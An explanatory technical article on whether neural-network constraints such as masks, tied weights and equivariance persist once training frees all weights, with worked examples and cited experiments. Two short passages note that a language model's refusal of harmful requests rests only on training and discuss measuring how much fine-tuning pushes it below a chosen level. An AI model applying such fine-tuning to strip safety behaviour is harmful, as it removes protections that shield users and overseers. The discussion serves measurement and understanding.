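# Do Architectural Constraints Survive Unconstrained Fine-Tuning?

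## What does it mean for a constraint to survive training?

An architectural constraint is a restriction that designers place on a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. They may hold some connections at zero, force several weights to share one value, or arrange the weights so that rotating a picture never changes the answer. Designers usually base these constraints on something they know about the problem. For example, a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, so a network should not have to learn to recognize cats separately at each position. Other people later train most networks further on new data, often with every weight free to change. Whether the constraint survives depends partly on that training and partly on how one defines survival.

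### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between neurons, and training as the adjustment of those strengths when the model makes mistakes.

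The loss is a single number that measures the mistakes, and gradient descent lowers it step by step. At each step a program works out the slope for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. It then moves every weight a short way against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 whose slope is 2 moves to 0.3. Most programs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes less computation but is somewhat noisy. Any weight with a nonzero slope moves, even if a designer chose its value deliberately, because the formula doesn't include the designer's intentions.

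Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on newer or narrower data. Training is unconstrained when every weight may change and nothing in the procedure enforces the property.

### Three places where a property can live

A property is safest when the program that runs the network enforces it. With a mask, the program multiplies chosen weights by zero every time it uses them. With tied weights, it stores one number and reads it in several places, so the copies cannot differ. Gradient descent changes the stored numbers, not the program, so it cannot break either rule. Unconstrained training in this case means that someone has edited the program to remove the rule.

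A property can also exist only in the starting weights. For example, a designer might set two weights equal, or a block of connections to zero, and then train the network normally. No rule enforces the property during training, so the first step can break it. Lifting a mask or untying weights puts a network in the same position, because the weights start with the values they had under the rule but are now free to change.

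Other behaviour comes from training. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) trained an image classifier with an extra loss term that penalised different outputs for a picture and its mirror image. The penalty encouraged mirror symmetry, but the program did not require it. Similarly, a language model declines harmful requests because it was trained to, not because the program requires it. Unconstrained training removes the penalty or the examples that taught the behaviour, so the behaviour can then drift with every step.

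"Unconstrained" fine-tuning excludes methods that loosen a constraint during training and then tighten it again so that the finished model obeys it exactly. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) belongs to this line of work. Because these methods restore the constraint, their results don't show whether it would have survived without the tightening.

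Fine-tuning without an architectural constraint can still use data that favour the constrained property. For example, a network may be free to lose its mirror symmetry but train on pictures together with their mirror images, which encourage it to stay symmetric. A property that survives this kind of training is weaker evidence than one that survives training on data that neither favour nor discourage it.

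### Structure and function

A convolution is a layer that slides a small filter along an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Take a row of five pixels and a filter with three weights, a, b and c. The filter fits in three positions, so the layer has three outputs, and the whole operation is multiplication by this matrix:

```
a  b  c  0  0
0  a  b  c  0
0  0  a  b  c
```

An unconstrained layer would have fifteen free weights here, while the convolution has three. The reduction is larger for real images. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes out a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image as a matrix with 64 entries, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 are nine values repeated four times each. All matrices with that pattern form the constraint subspace, a flat nine-dimensional slice through a 64-dimensional space.

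The zeros and repeats in the weights are a structural property, which anyone can check without running the network. They are there to produce a functional property, which concerns what the network computes: when a pattern in the image moves one pixel to the right, the response moves one place to the right, except at the borders. Checking this property requires running the network on images.

Now suppose we remove the constraint, so that all fifteen entries can change independently. At first the layer computes the same output as before. But the three copies of *a* multiply different pixels, so their slopes generally differ, and the next training step can make the copies unequal. If that happens while the zeros stay at zero, the connections are still local, but the layer no longer treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

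The general term for the functional property is equivariance, which builds on the idea of a group. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves unchanged whatever matters about an object. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after left-right reflection. A group is a collection of transformations that can be applied one after another and that satisfy the axioms given in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025): the bracketing of a sequence makes no difference, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse in the collection. Reflection gives a group of two members, "leave alone" and "reflect", since reflecting twice restores the picture. On the row of five pixels, reflecting swaps the first with the fifth and the second with the fourth.

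A function f is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, so transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For example, reflecting a picture should reflect a map of its edges. The label "cat" should stay the same, a special case called invariance. As *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization* (2020) points out, a stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, so designers can build an equivariant network by making each layer equivariant.

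The three-weight filter is equivariant under reflection exactly when a = c. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that symmetric filters make a convolution equivariant to left-right flips and that arbitrary filters do not. It also shows that a standard image classifier loses this property when it flattens the image into one long list before the final layers. Such a network can label a picture and its mirror image differently even if every filter is symmetric.

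A network can also have the function without the matching structure. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a network with two inputs whose first layer uses only one of them and whose output weight is zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, even though the first layer treats them differently. Trained networks do contain dead units of this sort.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equivariant network must have equivariant layers, apart from inactive units, if the network's function determines its weights up to rearrangements of the hidden units that leave the function unchanged. Earlier work had shown that this assumption holds for plain networks with tanh activations, but there were only partial results for deep ReLU networks.

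Even where it applies, the theorem guarantees only that the layers respect *some* version of the symmetry. With mirror symmetry, for example, each filter may be its own mirror image, or the filters may come in mirrored pairs that swap when the image is flipped. A network can therefore switch from one structure to another and still end up with a function that respects the symmetry. Xie and Smidt observed this in a small network. They trained it under a symmetry constraint until it settled on a poor solution, then removed the constraint completely. The weights left their original subspace and the equivariance error rose. The error then fell back to zero as the weights reached a different subspace, where the hidden layer had a different version of the symmetry. The network's function respected the symmetry again, even though its weights no longer satisfied the original constraint.

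### Impose, release, keep training

The basic experiment is to impose a constraint, train under it for a while, release it, and measure how much of the property it enforced remains as training continues. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this with convolution.

*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) reports an experiment in which 90 networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits under a rule that made the output invariant to quarter turns of the image. After 250 passes through the data, the rule was lifted and training continued on randomly turned images, with the distance of the layers from the constraint subspace recorded after every batch. In the most favourable of the three set-ups, this distance was about 0.005 after 50 steps with batches of 100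 images, and about 0.0000001 after 50 steps that each used the entire data set. The starting networks and the learning rate were the same, and only the noise in the steps differed. A report that a constraint "survived" therefore means little unless it also describes how the network was trained.

A constraint's apparent survival also means little without comparison to a network that never had the constraint. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) studied three models of molecules, none of them equivariant by design. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, failures of rotation symmetry accounted for 2% or less of the loss on held-out data. When networks can learn a symmetry from data that quickly, a network that still has the symmetry after its constraint is removed may have relearned it.

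### Measures of survival

The most direct measure is the weights' distance from the constraint subspace. For example, a three-weight filter that began symmetric might be (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) after training. Averaging it with its mirror image, (0.7, 0.5, 0.9), gives the nearest symmetric filter, (0.8, 0.5, 0.8). The difference is (0.1, 0, −0.1), which has length √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The trained filter has length 1.24, so the distance is about 11% of its length. This relative distance is often more useful because weights can grow during training, which makes a fixed distance matter less. The same method works for larger groups by averaging over every transformation in the group.

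When the constraint consists of zeros, d'Ascoli and colleagues use a simpler ratio. They divide the length of the vector of weights outside the permitted connections by the length of the vector of all weights. The ratio is zero at release. Whether a later value is large depends on how many connections the constraint forbade. If all entries in the 64-entry matrix above had the same size, the ratio would be the square root of 28/64, or 66%. A ratio from a released network needs to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

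Equivariance error measures how far a model's input-output behavior departs from a symmetry. The drifted filter returns 0.9 for the pixels (1, 0, 0) and 0.7 for their mirror image, (0, 0, 1). Shen and colleagues measure such discrepancies by transforming the input, running the model, undoing the transformation on the output, and taking the variance of the results over all transformations. For the two outputs here, the variance is 0.01. If the filter had drifted half as far, to (0.85, 0.5, 0.75), the variance would be 0.0025, a quarter as much.

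This holds beyond the example. Shen and colleagues proved that, close to the subspace, the error grows with the square of the distance from it, so a functional test can look almost perfect even after the weights have begun to leave. They also express the error as a percentage of the total loss, which is easy to read but can mislead. In one of their models, the percentage rose from 0.1% to 0.3% although the error itself had levelled off, because the rest of the loss kept falling.

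A transformation the network was not trained on is a good baseline for comparison. Shahverdi and colleagues rewarded a network for reproducing pictures consistently under left-right mirroring, then measured the relative equivariance error of its first layer. The error was 0.029 for left-right mirroring and 0.15 for up-down mirroring. Because up-down mirroring was not rewarded, its error indicates how much symmetry the network learned from the task alone.

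None of this helps much with behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, since nobody can write down the set of weights at which a language model refuses. The remaining option is to measure how many steps, examples or hours of computing it takes to push the behaviour below some chosen level. The result depends on the data, the learning rate and the skill of whoever is doing the fine-tuning. It is only an upper limit on the minimum required, because a better recipe may need less.

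## When does gradient descent keep a constraint that nothing enforces?

A network with two weights is enough to show a released constraint lasting in one case and breaking in another. Let the network compute f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the constraint be w₁ = w₂, so that swapping the two inputs doesn't change the output. The inputs have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. The correct outputs follow the same formula with target weights a₁ and a₂. Half the mean squared error then works out as

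L = ½(w₁ − a₁)² + ½(w₂ − a₂)²

and the slope for each weight is simply its gap from its target. Under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each gap has shrunk by a factor of e^(−t) after time t.

Suppose the designer unties the weights when both equal 0.5. If the targets are (1, 1), both weights follow 1 − 0.5e^(−t), so they stay equal even though nothing enforces it. If the targets are (1, 0.8), the first weight follows 1 − 0.5e^(−t) and the second follows 0.8 − 0.3e^(−t). Their difference is 0.2(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.126 at t = 1 and levels off at 0.2, the difference between the targets. Ordinary gradient descent behaves the same way. With targets (1, 0.8) and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to 0.55 and 0.53.

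Both runs use the same network, starting weights and learning rule, but swapping the two weights changes the loss in only one of them. Going from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.5) leaves the loss at 0.205 when the targets are (1, 1), but lowers it from 0.145 to 0.125 when the targets are (1, 0.8).

### A symmetric loss keeps symmetric weights symmetric

The same reasoning works for networks of any size. Here w is the full list of weights, and the gradient ∇L(w) is the matching list of slopes. Each member of a group acts on the weights through a matrix Q, which turns w into Qw. In the example, the group has two members, "leave alone" and "swap". The proof requires every Q to be orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, as swaps, reflections and rotations do. The transpose Qᵀ, which is Q flipped across its diagonal, then undoes Q. The fixed subspace is the set of all w with Qw = w for every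 Q in the group. In the example, it is the line w₁ = w₂.

Now suppose that L(Qw) = L(w) for every w and every Q.

1. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives Qᵀ∇L(Qw) = ∇L(w).
2. Multiplying by Q gives ∇L(Qw) = Q∇L(w), so transforming the weights transforms the gradient in the same way.
3. If w is in the fixed subspace, then Qw = w, and the previous line becomes ∇L(w) = Q∇L(w). The gradient is in the fixed subspace too.
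4. A step with learning rate η leads to w − η∇L(w). Since Q leaves both terms unchanged, the new weights are still in the fixed subspace.

The fixed subspace is therefore an invariant set, meaning that training that starts there never leaves. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) gives this result for gradient flow and summarizes it as "isotropy can only grow over time", where isotropy is the group of transformations that leave the current weights unchanged. The argument above holds for any step size η, so it also covers ordinary gradient descent. Training also stays in the subspace under weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, because orthogonal matrices preserve length.

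Physicists had long relied on a close relative of this result. To find a rotationally symmetric solution of a field equation, they would find the best symmetric candidate and assume that it solved the full problem. Palais (1979), in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*, cites Weyl's derivation of the Schwarzschild solution to Einstein's equations as an early example and works out when the assumption is safe. The principle is that if the slope at a symmetric point is zero in every symmetric direction, it is zero in every direction, which makes the point a critical point. This follows from step 3. The gradient at a symmetric point lies inside the fixed subspace, so if it has no component there, it must be zero.

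For neural networks, this means that if the loss has the matching symmetry and training under a constraint has stopped completely, lifting the constraint doesn't restart it. But the stopping point need not be a minimum of the full loss. Palais gives the function x² − y², which doesn't change when y becomes −y. The origin is its lowest point along the symmetric line y = 0 but a saddle in the whole plane. Gradient descent from (1, 0) converges to the origin, but from (1, 0.001) the y coordinate grows without limit. The theorem covers only weights exactly on the subspace and doesn't determine whether small departures from it grow.

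The transformations must also be orthogonal. Palais considers the shears that send (q, p) to (q + tp, p) for any number t. They leave the function f = p unchanged, and the points they fix are exactly those with p = 0. But the gradient of f is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to that line, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes (3, 0) to (3, −0.1). The proof fails at step 2 because the transpose of a shear doesn't undo it.

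### Symmetries that hold whatever the data

Some symmetries come from the way a network is wired. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The loss therefore stays the same on every example, and so on every batch. This is much stronger than a symmetry of the average loss, because the four steps apply to each noisy step of SGD.

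In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) define an invariant set of SGD as a set of parameter values that training never leaves once inside, whatever the batch size, learning rate or sequence of batches. They prove that the parameter values for which two neurons in a layer have equal incoming weights, equal biases (the constants added to their weighted sums) and equal outgoing weights form such a set, so two neurons that become identical in these ways stay identical. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 9,900 of these sets, one for each pair of neurons in the same layer.

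The outgoing weights have to match too, because the slope for each incoming weight depends on them. Two neurons that multiply an input x by v₁ and v₂ and apply a function σ contribute u₁σ(v₁x) + u₂σ(v₂x) to the output. The slope for v₁ is the output error times u₁σ′(v₁x)x, where σ′ is the derivative of σ, and the slope for v₂ has the same form. If both their incoming and outgoing weights match, the neurons have equal slopes. But if v₁ = v₂ = 1 while u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.4, then with ReLU as σ, an input of 1 and a correct output of 2, the error is −1.1. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 then makes the incoming weights unequal, taking v₁ to 1.055 and v₂ to 1.044.

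Gradient descent can keep a constraint that nothing enforces, and this has been known as a nuisance since the 1980s. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) warned that a network whose weights all start equal can never learn a solution that needs unequal ones. They recommended small random starting weights, which remain standard.

The same problem arises when engineers enlarge a partly trained language model by copying its neurons. They usually rescale the outgoing weights so that the copies together contribute what the original did. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes adding a little random noise to the new weights so that the copies can diverge. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the inner width of a language model's expert blocks halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens.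 Copying both the incoming and the outgoing weights led to clearly worse final results than the other starting schemes they tried, once all the schemes had been scaled properly. They attribute this to copies receiving identical gradients and so remaining redundant, and report that it happens with two quite different optimisers, AdamW and Muon. Their remedy keeps the copied weights, but discards the optimiser's stored momentum for the new ones and gives them their own learning-rate schedule. An engineer who wanted the neurons to stay tied would have to avoid both changes.

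A dead neuron can also stay dead. Suppose a neuron contributes u·tanh(vx), with u = v = 0. The gradient for u contains the factor tanh(0), which is zero, and the gradient for v contains the factor u, which is also zero, so neither weight changes, whatever the data. Chen and colleagues prove this for any neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, as long as its activation function gives 0 at 0. Tanh, ReLU and most modern activation functions meet this condition. The logistic function, which Rumelhart and colleagues used in most of their experiments, gives 0.5 at 0, so u would normally have a nonzero gradient and the neuron would become active again.

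The same effect matters in LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) and *Stable-LoRA* (2026) both explain that if A and B both start at zero, neither is trained. The usual choice is to set B to zero and A to random values. The correction still starts at zero, so the model initially behaves the same in both cases, but B now receives a gradient and training proceeds. What the network computes at release is therefore not enough to tell whether it will learn.

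These invariant sets can also act as barriers. Gradient flow that starts with w₁ > w₂ cannot reach w₁ < w₂ if the line between them is invariant. This is harmless in an ordinary network, because swapping the two neurons moves the weights to the other side without changing the function. Xie and Smidt show that the two sides may contain different functions under an equivariance constraint, since the swap may lead outside the constrained space. Training can then get stuck on the side without the good solution. This helps explain their experiment in which a network escaped a poor solution after they removed its constraint, which gave the weights more directions to move in and let them go around the barrier.

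ReLU networks also have a symmetry that isn't orthogonal. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves its contribution unchanged. Arjevani and Field show that this kind of symmetry leads to a conserved quantity under gradient flow, which here is the squared length of the outgoing weights minus that of the incoming weights. So a neuron that starts with the two lengths equal keeps them equal. With finite steps, the quantity is only approximately conserved. For example, a neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 2 starts with a difference of 4 − 1 = 3. With an input of 1, an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights to 1.2 and 2.1, and the difference becomes 4.41 − 1.44 = 2.97.

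### Why a single zero usually moves

A single connection set to zero is not protected in this way. Flipping the sign of one weight normally changes the network's output, so no symmetry of the wiring fixes just that weight at zero. In the two-weight network with w₂ = 0 and targets (1, 0.8), the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is −0.8, so w₂ starts to grow immediately.

With targets (1, 0), the average slope for w₂ at zero is zero, so the connection stays absent. This holds because, in this data, the second input doesn't affect the correct answer and is uncorrelated with the first. A single example can still give a nonzero slope. With w₁ = 0.5 and the input (1, 2), the network outputs 0.5 instead of the correct 1, so the error is −0.5 and the slope for w₂ is −0.5 × 2 = −1. If SGD draws only this example, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w₂ from 0 to 0.1. Over the whole data set,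 the slopes from other examples cancel this one. In a deeper network, such cancellation is unlikely unless something about the task guarantees it.

The way a program stores a weight can change this result. If it stores w₂ as a product p × q and sets both factors to zero, both stay at zero because the slope for each is a multiple of the other. The connection is then dead, like the tanh neuron. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, uses this to impose constraints. Writing chosen combinations of weights as products creates the necessary symmetry, and enough weight decay then pulls those combinations to zero.

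### Symmetries that need symmetric data

Unlike swapping neurons, rotating every image changes the network's inputs. A rotation can be made to act on the weights, but this leaves the loss unchanged only if the data have the same distribution after rotation. In the earlier example, suppose both weights are 0.5, the target weights are (1, 1), and the only training input is (1, 2), whose correct output is 3. The network outputs 1.5, so the slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights are −1.5 and −3. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.65 and 0.8, so they are no longer equal even though the correct rule is symmetric.

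Adding the swapped input (2, 1), also with the correct output 3, fixes this. Its slopes are −3 and −1.5, so the average over the two examples is −2.25 for each weight, and both weights move to 0.725. Nordenfors and colleagues prove the general version. If the weights are symmetric and the data set contains every transformed copy of every example in equal proportion, the gradient equals the original gradient averaged over the group, and such an average is always symmetric.

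Their proof uses the fact that running a network on a rotated image and rotating the output back has the same effect as leaving the image alone and transforming the weights. The loss on the fully augmented data is therefore the average of the original loss over all transformed versions of the weights. Transforming the weights again only reorders the terms in that average, so the augmented loss has the symmetry that the general theorem requires.

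A symmetry of the training procedure is not enough for the invariance theorem to apply, because the theorem requires starting weights in the fixed subspace. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, point out that when SGD trains a fully connected network from Gaussian random starting weights, rotating the whole data set produces correspondingly rotated functions with the same probabilities. But each individual network still starts at random weights outside the fixed subspace, so the theorem does not apply to it.

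Nordenfors and colleagues need several conditions, and each can fail on its own.

The data must be symmetric or fully augmented. With targets (1, 0.8) and no augmentation, the weights become unequal, as before. Adding swapped copies of those data keeps the weights equal, but they settle at (0.9, 0.9) with a loss of 0.01 that training can't remove. The constraint survives here because the augmentation imposes it again, with some loss of accuracy. The originals and their copies must also be equally common. In the example with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), if the original appears three times as often as its copy, the average slopes are −1.875 and −2.625, and the weights separate. Random augmentation in small batches produces the same kind of imbalance by chance. Nordenfors and colleagues therefore prove their result for gradient flow and full gradient descent, and leave SGD as an open question.

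The function between layers must be equivariant. Functions such as ReLU that act on each pixel separately meet this condition for image rotations, which only move pixels around. They may not meet it when a layer's outputs represent arrows in space. Rotating the arrow (1, −1) anticlockwise by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0, 1). A network that combines equivariant weight matrices with this ReLU isn't equivariant, so transforming the data is no longer equivalent to transforming the weights. The loss must also stay the same when outputs and targets are transformed together, which is automatic for labels such as "cat" that don't change under rotation.

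Any constraints that remain in force must be compatible with the symmetry. Nordenfors and colleagues compared two kinds of 3×3 filter in their experiment with quarter turns. One allowed nonzero weights only in a cross shape, which looks the same after a quarter turn. The other allowed them only in a skewed shape with the top-left corner but not all four corners. A filter with the skewed shape can be symmetric under quarter turns only if all its corners are zero. Averaged over the four turns, the gradient pushes all four corners equally, but only the permitted ones can change, so the first step makes the filter lopsided even if the data are perfectly symmetric.

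Mathematically, the condition is that deleting a filter's forbidden entries and averaging the filter over the group must give the same result in either order. The cross meets this condition, but the skewed shape does not. A filter with a single 1 in the top-left corner shows why. Deleting first changes nothing, because the skewed shape permits that corner, and averaging then puts 0.25 in every corner. Averaging first and then deleting leaves 0.25 only in the permitted corners.

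A causal layer, in which each output depends only on inputs up to its own point in time, also fails. In the smallest version, the first output is ax₁ + bx₂ and the second is cx₂, where x₂ is the earlier input. Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs only if a = c and b = 0. But the averaged gradient is the same for b and for the missing connection from x₁ to the second output. Only b can change, so training can move it away from zero.

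Most common designs, including fully connected, residual and attention layers, pass this test for the symmetries that Nordenfors and colleagues consider. Any design also passes when every weight is free, because there are then no forbidden entries to delete. The risk comes from releasing one constraint while keeping another that conflicts with it.

The last condition concerns how the program stores the weights. Suppose it stores w₂ as 2c and trains c. Any change in c produces twice the change in w₂, and the slope for c is also twice as large, so w₂ moves four times as fast for the same gap. With targets (1, 1), the first weight follows 1 − 0.5e^(−t) as before and the second follows 1 − 0.5e^(−4t). The loss is symmetric and both weights end at 1, but they differ by as much as 0.24 during training. Nordenfors and colleagues rule this out by requiring an orthonormal parametrisation, in which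 the stored numbers correspond to perpendicular directions of equal length. Without it, they can still prove that the symmetric stopping points are the same as under the enforced constraint, but not that training stays symmetric before reaching them. When they tested cross-shaped filters stored as mixtures of randomly chosen ones, the networks drifted further from the subspace.

Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, can cause a similar distortion because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slopes. This is harmless if the symmetry only swaps weights, since equal slopes still produce equal steps. But if the loss is symmetric under reflection across the line w₂ = 2w₁, Adam can leave that line. At (1, 2), the gradient must point along the line, so it might be (−1, −2). Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then moves to (1.1, 2.2), which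 is still on the line. With the same learning rate, Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, to about (1.1, 2.1), which is off the line.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only the constraints that the symmetry requires. A convolution has shared weights, and zeros outside its small filter. If the weights become free and training continues on images shifted by every possible amount, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, the gradient is the same at every position, so the weights stay shared. But shift symmetry also allows a filter as large as the whole image. The zeros can therefore become nonzero, changing in the same way at every position, and the layer can lose its locality while its weights remain exactly shared.

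## Do small departures from a constraint die out or grow?

The invariance theorem applies only to weights that lie exactly on the constraint subspace. Real training rarely keeps them there, because rounding errors and noisy gradients from small batches push them off it. Stability across the subspace describes whether these small departures shrink or grow as training continues.

In the earlier network with f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and targets (1, 1), departures shrink. Each weight's gap from its target decays as e^(−t), so the difference between the two weights does too. Networks with more than one layer multiply weights together, which can make departures grow instead.

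### A tie that blocks the solution

Let f = w₁w₂x, and let the correct output be −x. If the inputs have mean zero and variance one, half the mean squared error is

L = ½(w₁w₂ + 1)²

Swapping the weights never changes the output, so weights that start equal stay equal. But the task needs a product of −1, and the product of two equal numbers can't be negative. Under gradient flow, the weights follow

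dw₁/dt = −(1 + w₁w₂)w₂
dw₂/dt = −(1 + w₁w₂)w₁

If both equal w, then dw/dt = −(1 + w²)w, so they shrink towards zero, where the loss is 0.5. Both slopes are zero there, so lifting the constraint doesn't restart training.

Now let g = w₁ − w₂ be the gap between the weights. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dg/dt = (1 + w₁w₂)g

Near zero, the gap therefore grows exponentially at a rate of about 1. Suppose rounding leaves the weights at 0.0000005 and −0.0000005, a gap of 10^(−6). At time t, the gap is roughly 10^(−6) × e^t, which reaches 1 after about 14 time units. Growth slows as w₁w₂ approaches −1, and the weights settle at 1 and −1, which solve the task exactly.

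For most of that time, the gap stays small and the loss barely changes. At t = 10, the gap is 0.022 and the loss is 0.4999. The loss then falls to 0.27 at t = 14 and about 0.00002 at t = 17. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a small gap by about 1.1 at each step, so the gap takes about 145 steps to grow from 10^(−6) to 1. A test stopped after 50 steps would show the tie almost perfectly intact.

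Whether the gap shrinks or grows also depends on the data. If the correct output is x instead of −x, the gap changes at the rate w₁w₂ − 1, which is negative while the product is below 1. Tied weights that start at 0.5 rise to 1 and solve the task, and any tiny gap between them halves on the way. Fine-tuning this network on −x then changes the rate to 1 + w₁w₂, so the gap immediately starts to grow, and the tie breaks after about 14 time units. A constraint that was stable throughout the original training can therefore become unstable when the task changes.

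### Curvature inside and outside the subspace

The origin in this example is a saddle point. Moving from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.510, but moving to (0.1, −0.1) lowers it to 0.490. Constrained training can only move in the first direction, so the origin is a minimum under the constraint.

Nordenfors and colleagues prove a general result for equivariance constraints and fully augmented data, under the conditions described earlier. They call a stopping point strictly stable if the loss curves upwards in every direction training can move. If a point in the constraint subspace is strictly stable when the weights are free, it is also strictly stable under the constraint, because the directions the constraint allows are a subset of the free ones. The reverse need not hold, because the loss may curve downwards in a direction the constraint blocks.

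Their counterexample is a one-layer network with an exponential output. Its smallest version has two weights, and its average loss can be sinh(w₁) × sinh(w₂). Near zero this is almost exactly w₁w₂, the same saddle as before. A departure can grow only if the loss curves downwards somewhere, because two runs of gradient flow on a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss never get farther apart.

Nordenfors and colleagues also work out how a network moves just after release, under gradient flow and with the orthonormal parametrisation described earlier. Write its weights as X + Y, where X is the nearest point in the subspace and Y is the departure. To a first approximation, X continues exactly as it would under the constraint, while Y follows

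dY/dt = −H(X)Y

where H(X) is the matrix of curvatures of the augmented loss at X. Directions with positive curvature shrink, and those with negative curvature grow. In principle, then, an engineer could estimate these curvatures before lifting a constraint and predict which departures to expect.

### Releasing a rotation constraint

Nordenfors and colleagues measured such departures in the experiment described earlier, in which they lifted a quarter-turn constraint from digit classifiers after 250 passes through the training data. Each network had three convolutional layers and a fully connected final layer, and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. They then freed the weights within each filter's permitted shape, halved the learning rate to 0.00025 and continued training from the same networks with four batch sizes. The images were still rotated by random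 quarter turns, so the data continued to favour the symmetry.

These are the results for the cross-shaped filters stored in the orthonormal way, the most favourable set-up:

| Images per step | Training after release | Distance from the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data set | 50 steps | about 0.0000001 |
| 100 | 10 passes, or 6,000 steps | about 0.005 after 50 steps, settling near 0.001 |
| 25 | 10 passes, or 24,000 steps | settling near 0.001 |
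| 1 | 10 passes, or 600,000 steps | large and growing drift |

The full-batch result agrees with the invariance theorem, but it is weak evidence of stability. Fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.00025 cover only 0.0125 time units. A departure with a growth rate of 1, as in the product example, would grow by about 1% in that time.

The runs with 100 images per step cover 1.5 time units and are more informative. The weights' distance from the subspace fell and then levelled off above zero. This would happen if the curvature pulled the weights back while lopsided batches kept pushing them away. For example, a distance that shrinks by 10% at every step but receives a random push of 0.01 in either direction settles at a typical size of about 0.02.

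With one image per step, the noise is stronger, but the run is also longer, at 150 time units. The larger drift could come from the stronger noise or from a slow instability that didn't have time to show in the shorter runs. Nordenfors and colleagues expected noisier training to cause more drift, but they also point out that their theorem allows the subspace to be unstable in this set-up.

In a second experiment, fully connected networks started at random points in the constraint subspace, without any constrained training first, and trained for 50 full-batch steps on augmented data. The weights left the subspace for all four symmetries tested, although they stayed closer to it than those of networks trained without augmentation. They tended to drift more slowly under more restrictive symmetries. Symmetric weights could use 25% of the dimensions under quarter turns alone, but only 0.13% under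 shifts and quarter turns together.

Exact full-batch gradient descent should have produced no drift, so something must have pushed the weights off the subspace. Rounding could have done this. So could the augmentation, because programs usually apply a random sample of transformations instead of applying every transformation to every image, so even full-batch training isn't perfectly symmetric.

### Leaving one symmetric subspace for another

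A network whose departure grows may end up symmetric again in a different way. This happened in the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which Xie and Smidt released a network from a poor solution. Their task didn't change when three of the inputs were in a different order. Under the constraint, the weights from those inputs to a block of three hidden neurons had to follow this pattern, with one row for each neuron:

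```
a  b  b
b  a  b
b  b  a
```

A "teacher" network with the same pattern supplied the correct outputs, so a perfect solution existed. The three neurons are identical along the line a = b, which is the barrier described earlier. The constrained network had started on the wrong side of it.

Once all the weights were free, the poor minimum turned out to be a saddle. The loss kept falling throughout the temporary rise in equivariance error, and the weights ended at the teacher's values with the rows in a different order, for example:

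```
b  a  b
a  b  b
b  b  a
```

The output is the sum of the hidden neurons, so the order of the rows doesn't affect it. But the new matrix has diagonal entries b, b and a, so it breaks the original rule unless a = b.

The teacher and the input distribution were both symmetric, so lowering the loss led the network back to a symmetric function. On a task without that symmetry, lowering the loss would not lead it back. Even with symmetric data, Xie and Smidt found that releasing the constraint only sometimes helped, and they don't yet know in general when releasing it turns a poor minimum into a saddle.

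### Networks that start with identical neurons

Another way to test stability is to start a network exactly on an invariant set and see what dislodges it. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, did this with ConstNet, an image classifier in which almost all weights start at zero and all the neurons in a layer initially compute the same thing. In exact arithmetic, these neurons would stay identical throughout training.

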